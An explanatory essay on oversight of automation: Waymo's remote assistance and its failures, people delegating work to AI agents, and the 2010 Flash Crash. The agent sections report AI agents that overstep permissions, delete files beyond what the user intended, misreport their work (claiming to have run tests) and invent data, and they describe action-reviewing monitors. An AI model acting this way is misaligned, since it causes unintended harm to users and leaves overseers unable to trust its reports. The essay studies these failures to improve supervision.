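| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the car proposes | 100 to 140 milliseconds |
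| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, move the car a short distance, or steer it as a last resort | Not disclosed |

Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The company says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a much narrower tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

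Steering has to be performed continuously, so delay matters more when remote staff steer a car than when they only give advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and nearly 9 metres at 65 mph, which is a good reason for Tesla's speed limit.

Markey's office also treats the longer communication delay between Waymo's cars and its remote staff in the Philippines as a serious risk. When staff are giving advice, an extra tenth of a second in each direction is small compared with the seconds a person needs to look at the scene, or the minutes a car may wait for someone to become free.

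The office makes a stronger objection to the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer when it requests help because it can't interpret the scene.

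### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to go, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests came so close together that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

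The requests were simple, but the company had to answer too many of them at the same time. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request an hour, and each request takes one person a minute to answer, the work comes to 1,000 minutes an hour, enough to occupy about 17 people. If the requests arrive independently, the number of people needed at any moment has a standard deviation of about four (the square root of 17), so 30 staff will almost always be enough.

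A power cut puts all the cars in difficulty at once, so their requests for help aren't independent. If each car meets a dark traffic light every three minutes and requests help, the fleet needs about 333 people to respond. A car waiting for an answer doesn't reach the next dark light, so the backlog is limited, and the fleet slows down until requests arrive only as fast as the staff can answer them. Thirty people can answer 1,800 requests an hour, which keeps only 90 cars moving if each car sends 20 requests per hour of driving.

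| Questions per car per hour of driving | Staff needed so that no car waits | Cars moving with 30 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 33 | 900 |
| 5 | 83 | 360 |
| 20 | 333 | 90 |

The table is slightly optimistic because it uses averages. It also leaves out the effect of stopped cars on traffic. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. A worker who takes the next question from a common pool may spend a minute on a car that can't move until another one does.

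Doubling the staff to 60 would still leave 820 of the 1,000 cars waiting, and most of those people would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A company can do more by making the cars request help less often or by taking some off the road. Waymo did both. During the power cut it had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Afterwards it updated the software so that cars would cross dark intersections "more decisively", and said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

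With the update, the car again makes a judgement that Waymo had given to people as a precaution. The change is reasonable because a check that works only when few cars need it is a poor safeguard in an emergency. The 7,000 crossings are also encouraging, but people had confirmed some of them, so they don't show how well the cars would have done alone.

Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or passes work to another centre. This prevents new trips from adding to the queue, but a car already on the road with a passenger still needs a response from the staff.

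A backlog also makes any rule for how long a car should wait before acting alone unreliable. The calculation for the Electric Elves assistants assumed that a person replies at a known rate, and a backlog lowers that rate for every car at once. Each car should then stop waiting sooner, but it needs somewhere safe to go.

### Gridlock after the fireworks

Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026. Some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out. Waymo's roadside crew removed some cars and tow trucks took others. One car caught fire after driving over fireworks, but nobody was hurt.

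The trigger was a blocked road, which remote staff could not have cleared by giving advice or steering the cars. The work passed to roadside crews, who take much longer over each car and may have to get through the same traffic to reach it. If two crews each need 45 minutes per car, a dozen stranded cars keep them busy for four and a half hours. Such an incident can therefore overwhelm the roadside crews even when remote staff have plenty of time.

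A flat battery makes the delay worse, because a car that could have driven away when the road cleared now needs a tow. This suggests a rule for sending cars home, or keeping them away from an event, before their charge runs low. Waymo told the press that it was working to improve its operations during major disruptions, but Clark found no specific rule change and no account of the incident on the company's own channels.

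### Closed lanes and California's freeway ban

The power cut produced too many requests for help. Cars that drove into closed freeway lanes sent too few, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure doesn't request help with it. Remote staff don't watch the cars, so they are unlikely to notice the mistake in time.

Waymo had already recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 after several entered closed ramps or lanes. A recall of this kind can consist of a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo gives two possible causes: the car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better recognition would solve only the first problem, since the second requires a better ranking of the car's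 aims.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The three later incidents are evidence that the update was not enough. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incident involving three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, before the update. If these are the incidents that Rivers dates to 9 November, the evidence against the update is weaker, but the date in the recall documents is probably more reliable.

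California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars, while still working on a permanent remedy.

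The ban removes the function instead of reassigning it. This is a crude solution, but asking remote staff to confirm every freeway lane would recreate December's queue. Asking them only about doubtful lanes wouldn't help with closures that the car fails to detect. A feed of planned roadworks could warn cars before they arrive, but its reliability would depend on the crews who keep it up to date.

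### When a police officer takes over

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about intersections where people direct traffic by hand. A traffic light normally determines who goes next. When a police officer directs traffic, that function passes to the officer, whose signals take precedence over the light. The officer is outside Waymo's system and may have no link to the car or its remote staff. The handover works only if the car recognises the officer's signals, and the officer can tell whether it has only by watching what it does next.

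When a person directs traffic by hand, the car has to work out whether that person has authority, whether the gesture is meant for it, and how long the instruction lasts. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

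Most drivers would assume that an officer's order to stop remains in force until the officer waves them on. A programmer can give the car the same rule by making it store the order and wait for a new signal, even if it loses sight of the officer. But if the officer leaves, the car could wait indefinitely. A remote worker could look through the cameras and confirm that the officer has gone. This would be a good use of remote help on an ordinary day, but it would be less dependable in a power cut. Police directed traffic by hand in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out, so cars would have needed help with officers and with dark lights at the same time.

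Police can also take control of a whole freeway with a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic behind it while crews clear the road ahead. Shortly before the ban, a Waymo car tried to pass one of these patrol cars, driving briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Hogan recalls also being confused by a first traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the police car. When a car's software can't interpret what police are doing, it needs a similar default, such as staying behind the patrol car while asking for help.

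### The safety record and the rules

In their first 127 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

This is strong evidence for letting the car do the driving. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because a crash rate per mile mostly reflects ordinary days and does not count blocked streets. In a power cut, many of a fleet's cars can stop at once for the same reason because they share software and remote staff, whereas human drivers make separate mistakes. An average over all roads can also hide a specific danger to road workers behind a line of cones.

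The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. In a statement accompanying the report, Senator Edward J. Markey's office calls on NHTSA to investigate, and Markey says he is working on a bill to restrict the use of remote operators. For now, federal regulators mostly act after something goes wrong, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In November 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an earlier update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. Zoox is an exception because it operates under a federal exemption that expressly allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

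California has more control in advance because companies need its permits, and its rules cover the training of remote staff. A consortium of vehicle companies published its own best practice in 2023, which limits remote assistance to information and advice. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against it.

International rules also distinguish helping a car from driving it. The UN's Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since a 2022 amendment an automated driving system can meet this requirement if it complies with national technical rules and traffic law. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, allows a "remote intervention operator" to assist from outside but not to drive. Waymo's advisers would fit that description, but a Tesla employee steering a car would not. Germany requires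 a technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle or approve manoeuvres it proposes. A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025.

Such rules could easily limit the number of cars per remote worker, but a limit would not have prevented the queue in San Francisco unless it was strict enough to leave most of the staff idle on normal days. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that regulators should make companies prove that their cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could cut the phone network as well as the power, leaving every car without remote help. Waymo designs its cars to pull over when they lose the connection. A useful test would therefore check whether several hundred cars can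 pull over at once and still leave room for an ambulance.

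## People delegating work to AI agents

In one software update, Waymo moved a judgement about dark traffic lights from its remote staff back to its cars. People who delegate work to AI agents face similar changes every few months, as new models become able to do tasks people used to keep for themselves. These agents are language models with tools for running code, editing files and sending messages, including to other agents. They mostly write software and do research, and their users largely decide what to delegate and how closely to watch them.

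### How quickly the best division changes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for watching for problems while a model trains and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

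These differences affect whether delegating saves any time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes one hour. If the agent fails, the person throws its work away and starts again by hand. With a success rate *p*, the person spends on average

1 + 3(1 − *p*) hours

Delegating therefore saves time only if the agent succeeds more than a third of the time.

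| Success rate | Where the rate comes from | Person's average time | Compared with three hours by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 3.31 hours | 19 minutes lost |
| 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 2.62 hours | 23 minutes saved |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 1.63 hours | 82 minutes saved |
| 25% | Code that serves models | 3.25 hours | 15 minutes lost |

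In this example, the average task wasn't worth delegating in March but was by October. A single level of autonomy for all research work would still be a mistake, because delegating everything would lose time on serving code, and delegating nothing would give up the large time saving on monitoring. Checking probably also takes longer for some types of work, so each type has its own threshold for delegation.

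OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, in which case the rise in success rate doesn't measure how much the agents improved. For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the delegated work to half, with serving making up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52%. Whether the agents improved or researchers learned which tasks to give them, a division of work fixed in March would have been out of date by October.

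Counting only unaided successes also leaves out much of the useful work. In an earlier OpenAI report, from September, people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI. Anthropic uses a looser measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

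### What the settings prescribe and what users do

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve every file change and every command. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, applied to each small step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but concedes that it keeps users from starting a large task and walking away. Users can turn the checks off, but Anthropic advises against this outside an isolated environment. Auto mode is a compromise in which a second program reviews each action before it runs, looking for destructive ones such as deleting files in bulk.

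People who work under the default approve 93% of actions, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. A careful user would do the same if 93 actions in 100 were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve without looking. The share of harmful actions that users refuse would be more informative. The software developer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. He prefers auto mode, though he notes that auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of the cases at issue.

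Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user stops it.

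Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. But the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and the sample includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the study's publication in February, a user needed about five a day. People who use the agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start, so experience may explain less of the difference than it seems.

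The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady, with no jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone.

Claude Code also stops its own work to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The study sorted half a million completed turns and half a million interruptions by reason. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

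A user who picks from an agent's options makes the final decision, but the agent has already limited the choice by selecting those options. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, therefore distinguish formal authority from effective influence. They argue that approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation. Otherwise the approval is only a formality, and the person may be blamed for an outcome they couldn't control.

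Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. About 0.8% of all the actions, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

Claude did the classifying because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the conversations. Staff checks on internal data found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower. The data also come from one supplier and mostly concern software, which people can test more easily than legal or medical work. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. The study shows that many experienced users stop approving each step, but it didn't measure how many serious mistakes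 they then caught. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that let its agents run without interruption.

### Mistakes that are hard to notice

Watching and interrupting an agent works only for mistakes that the user can see. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. The term excludes cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. An agent can therefore finish a job and count as a success in figures like OpenAI's, but still fail the person who delegated it, for example by changing files it had no permission to touch.

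The researchers collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They first read posts until they had 15 from each community that described failures, and drew up categories from those 120. A language model then searched larger samples for types of failure they had missed, and the first author reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. They include overstepping authority, misreporting what the agent did, and using up time and money without making progress.

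A second program, also based on a language model, sorted all the posts and found failures in 4,367, or 2.7%. To test it, two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing its answers. About 95% of the labels it assigned were right, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures the researchers had identified. They chose this trade-off because they wanted reliable examples more than a complete count.

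The 2.7% figure is a poor measure of how often agents fail, because people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences and many posts in these communities don't concern delegated work. The community for Claude users produced 46% of the posts describing failures, compared with 13% from a slightly larger community for people who run models on their own computers. The most likely explanation is that the two groups discuss different things.

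To learn how often the failures occur, Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of them to 73 experienced users. One of the failures participants had encountered most often was an agent that kept running without making progress, which fits Anthropic's finding that users interrupt agents for being slow or stuck. The fewest participants had experienced an exposure of sensitive information, but they could report only the exposures they had discovered.

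Participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. They were judging described scenarios, and the link could run in either direction, since people may rate a failure as severe partly because they would discover it late. The result is still a reason to be cautious about relying on users to interrupt an agent. Users will stop an agent that is visibly stuck, but they have no reason to stop one that wrongly reports having run the tests. Participants who had already experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than those who hadn't, so new users may need more help from the software in noticing these failures.

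### Terms for each task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. It argues that a delegator not only divides a job into pieces but also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes the agent's role and limits clear, and needs some basis for trusting the agent. Either party can be a person or a machine.

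The difficult part of delegating to software is transferring responsibility. If Hoc is right that machines can hold authority but not responsibility, a person who delegates to an agent gives up control over the details but remains answerable for all of them, so the terms of the delegation have to protect that person.

The framework lists eleven features of a task that should influence these terms, including its complexity, its cost and how much private information it requires. The two that matter most for supervision are verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (how easily someone can undo it). A mathematical proof that a computer can check requires little trust in whoever wrote it, while open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or expensive checking. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one. The table applies the two features to some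 ordinary tasks.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Fixing a bug in a separate copy of the code: let the agent work, then run the tests | Summarising research papers: let the agent work, then compare a sample with the originals |
| Hard to undo | Paying a list of invoices: check the list automatically before any money moves | Sending a client legal advice: a qualified person reads it and decides |

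Permission settings that treat every action alike ignore these differences. By default, Claude Code asks for approval of trivial edits as well as risky commands, which uses up attention the user needs for the risky ones. Zheng and colleagues also recommend setting authority separately for each action, so that an agent might be free to propose and run an experiment but need permission to change the experiment's aim.

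The right terms of delegation also change with circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed checkpoints when conditions are stable, and agents that call on a person as needed when conditions are less certain. The earlier calculations about when an assistant should ask apply here too.

### How many agents can one person oversee?

In management research, span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, asking how many an expert can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. The number depends on the task and on how much an error matters.

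OpenAI's researchers already supervise several agents at once. The Rundown AI reports that their agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, and that more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more simultaneous agents. Checking each hour of activity for ten minutes would take about 7.6 hours a day, leaving almost no time for anything else. Some of the activity is probably waiting for experiments to finish, but researchers must be leaving much of the rest unexamined or checking it very quickly. Some of those interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

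Better agents won't necessarily let one person supervise more of them. If an agent works for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of checking, one person can keep six agents busy. If a later model works for 100 minutes but produces twice as much to check, checking takes 20 minutes and one person can still keep only six busy. That number rises only if the same amount of work takes less time to check, for example because of automatic tests, or if the person decides to check less.

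### A misunderstanding along a chain

One way to supervise more agents is to put another agent in charge of them, so that a person delegates to an agent, which delegates to sub-agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread quickly along such a chain. They borrow another term from research on organisations, the zone of indifference, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, this range includes almost anything that doesn't violate a safety rule.

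Suppose a researcher asks an agent to free some space on a shared drive before Friday's training run.

| Step | What happens | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Person to agent | "Free some space on the shared drive before Friday's run" | Which old results the team still needs |
| Agent to sub-agent | "Delete every results folder that nobody has changed for 60 days" | The purpose of the task, and the fact that 60 days was the agent's guess |
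| Sub-agent to drive | It deletes 40 folders | The chance to undo the mistake |

One of the folders holds the results that the team compares every new model with. Nobody has changed it for months because it is finished. Neither instruction looks dangerous, and the sub-agent does exactly what it was asked. The researcher is answerable for the loss but has never heard of the 60-day rule.

If each handover preserves an instruction's meaning 95% of the time, two handovers preserve it 90% of the time and ten preserve it 60% of the time. If every recipient noticed and corrected half of the misunderstandings, ten handovers would preserve it 78% of the time. But agents built on the same model may misread an instruction in the same way, which would make them less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

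Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to question, and then to challenge whoever made it or ask a person. Agents may not do this, because their training inclines them to follow instructions and please the person giving them. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the authority gradient in aviation, where a large difference in rank stops junior crew from speaking up or being heard. But too much questioning would bring back the constant prompts that led users to turn approvals off.

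Some simple coordination rules would have prevented the loss without adding many questions. The agent could have passed on the original request with its own instruction, so that the sub-agent knew the aim was to free enough space for one run. It could also have given the sub-agent permission only to move folders to an archive on another drive, which would have freed the same space and been easy to reverse. The researcher would then have needed to approve only the permanent deletion, from a list that stated the 60-day rule.

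The framework is a proposal that draws on decades of research into human organisations. It includes no experiment showing that agents working under it make fewer mistakes.

### Agents that choose the next agent

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?*, ran an experiment on how agents pass work to each other. They use "AI scientist" to mean a system that carries out a research project from the data to the written report, usually with several specialised agents such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. Many of these systems follow a fixed sequence, but the researchers let the agent that had just finished choose the next one, based on the files produced so far, the unsolved problems and the remaining budget.

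The researchers modified three existing systems, ARK, Agent Laboratory and EvoScientist, without changing their agents, tools or permissions. The tasks came from a benchmark based on published papers, which gives the system a question and the raw data but withholds the paper. Agent Laboratory and EvoScientist each did ten tasks, and ARK did five of the same tasks. Each condition included everything in the one before it. The table shows the average scores.

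| Condition | What it adds | ARK | Agent Laboratory | EvoScientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N0 | Nothing: the original system | 16.66 | 5.47 | 15.99 |
| R1 | Messages between agents, in the original order | 17.40 | 9.63 | 12.07 |
| R2 | The current agent chooses the next one | 18.42 | 12.08 | 18.53 |
| R3 | A written contract for each piece of work, and a check of the result | 17.98 | 9.88 | 15.96 |

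All three systems scored highest when each agent chose the next one, and lower once the researchers added contracts and checks. But the researchers ran each combination of system, task and condition only once, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary between repeated runs. A few tasks also dominate the averages. Without one mathematics task, EvoScientist's gain from choosing the next agent shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.7.

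The apparent harm from contracts and checks is even less certain. In the two systems that did ten tasks, a single physics task accounts for nearly all of it. Without that task, EvoScientist scores 0.1 points higher with contracts and checks than without them, and Agent Laboratory scores 0.2 points lower. On a second benchmark, contracts and checks produced the largest average gain, but the results were erratic. On one task, Agent Laboratory's score rose from 0 to 100 with R3, while EvoScientist's fell from 12.5 to 0.

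Choosing the next agent cut Agent Laboratory's estimated cost per task from about $7 to $4, but raised EvoScientist's from $15 to $50. The researchers had intended to match the budgets, but they matched only the spending limits, not actual spending. EvoScientist's higher score may therefore be partly due to the extra work it did.

The records of individual runs are more informative about coordination than the averages. In EvoScientist's R2 run on the physics task, the reviewer noticed that the report was almost empty although the analysis existed. The next agent, chosen to fix this, wrote a 337-line report. In the R3 run on the same task, the reviewer found a wrong figure, and the planner correctly proposed changing the code. Control then stayed with the planner for six steps in a row, without any change to the scientific files, until the run reached its limit. The group had an agent able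 to fix the problem but never assigned it the work. A rule that passes control to a different agent, or to a person, after two steps without progress might have prevented this.

Other runs drifted from the task. Agent Laboratory analysed ten invented patients instead of the seven in the data it was given. In a neuroscience task, EvoScientist's own reviewer gave the work 8 out of 10 for consistency, but the outside evaluation found that several required comparisons were missing. Agents that check each other's work against the latest version of the plan can agree and still be answering the wrong question, so at least one check should compare the work with the original request.

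The checker in R3 also could not stop the work. It recorded whether the evidence supported a result and passed its verdict to the next agent, which could ignore it. Zheng and colleagues point out that a critic in a group of agents may identify a problem without having the authority to halt work. The experiment therefore tested a checker that could only advise, and it does not show whether one that could send work back would have done better.

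## Stability in markets and simulated societies of agents

Unlike the checker in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which could criticise another agent's work but not stop it, one program at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange can stop a whole market. On 6 May 2010, during the collapse in US share prices now known as the Flash Crash, it halted trading in a major contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed.

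Thousands of people and programs were trading that afternoon in 2010, and nobody had divided the work between them. A market can't work unless some traders supply liquidity, which means standing ready to buy when others want to sell. Many of the traders who performed this function had no duty to do so and could stop at any time.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official account from a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

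High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. These programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. According to the SEC and CFTC staff, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause, about half the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Resales like these counted towards the volume, so they made the fund's program sell faster.

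A calculation shows how this could escalate. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades within the next minute. The program responds by selling 0.09*m* more contracts. If *m* is 5, each sale leads to only 0.45 further sales, and the effect dies away. If *m* is above about 11, each minute's selling causes a larger amount of selling in the next.

As prices fell, programs at many firms paused automatically, and people then had to decide whether it was safe to resume. Some firms resumed trading, while others stayed out or offered much worse prices. Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but so many firms paused together that the market lost buyers when sellers most needed them. Similarly, Waymo's cars all requested help during the same power cut.

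| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 | The fall speeds up; the broad market loses 5 to 6% in four and a half minutes |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for the E-mini fall below 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange's program pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading in the E-mini resumes, and its price soon begins to rise |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
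| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The exchange's program guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If the chain would move the E-mini more than six index points, the program pauses trading. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place until an auction sets a single reopening price. Buyers who are afraid to bid first in a falling market can therefore return at the same time.

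Individual shares had no common rule of this kind. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The contrast with the E-mini is only weak evidence that the pause helped, because the E-mini was also one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world and had more buyers who might come back.

### The dispute over causes

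Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, which counts against the idea that they caused the crash by suddenly panicking. In a 2014 version of the paper, the researchers had argued that these traders contributed to the crash without causing it. The same trading habits can do more harm when buyers are scarce. High-frequency traders' programs often take the last few contracts on offer just before the price moves, which on a calm day makes the price change a few milliseconds sooner. In a falling market, this makes supplying liquidity riskier for slower traders, who may then hold back. The researchers couldn't measure this effect directly because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

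In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, tested this using every order for the E-mini, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the current one, and these had almost no effect on later prices. The researchers side with the official account, in which a large, badly executed sale hit an unsettled market. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but that doesn't establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that no one can rule out that a secret trading program reacted to his orders.

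They also found that published reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the same index as the E-mini, began to arrive late at about the time the crash began, so some of the prices traders saw were out of date. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started immediately. This happened shortly after the exchange's pause, so timing alone can't show whether the pause or the labels brought the buyers back, and the pause may have been necessary but not enough on its own.

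Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen offer a different explanation in a third paper called *The Flash Crash* (2019). Arbitrageurs buy in one market and quickly resell in another where the price is higher, which connects a large seller in Chicago with buyers elsewhere. If they stop, the seller meets only local buyers, who may be few (Menkveld 2017). Menkveld and Yueshen told INSEAD Knowledge that prices in different markets had diverged just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

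That order of events is better evidence than the timing of the crash as a whole, because it links the two problems stock by stock. It still isn't conclusive, since unusually heavy selling of a stock could both make its prices diverge and make it crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

These explanations are compatible. Late reports could have discouraged arbitrageurs, who have to compare prices, and without arbitrageurs the fund's program would have been selling to a shrinking group of buyers in Chicago. A study by the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011) gives some evidence that the trouble spread from futures to shares. Between 2:45 and 2:50, trading in the E-mini rose to eight times that in SPY, after adjusting for the difference in size.

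### August 2015, when pauses slowed the recovery

After the crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares, and in 2013 they began replacing the first version with a system called limit up–limit down. Under this system, a share can trade only within a band around its recent price. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges stop trading the share for at least five minutes. The exchange that lists the share then reopens trading.

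Share prices fell sharply on the morning of 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses that day. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Those 327 products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

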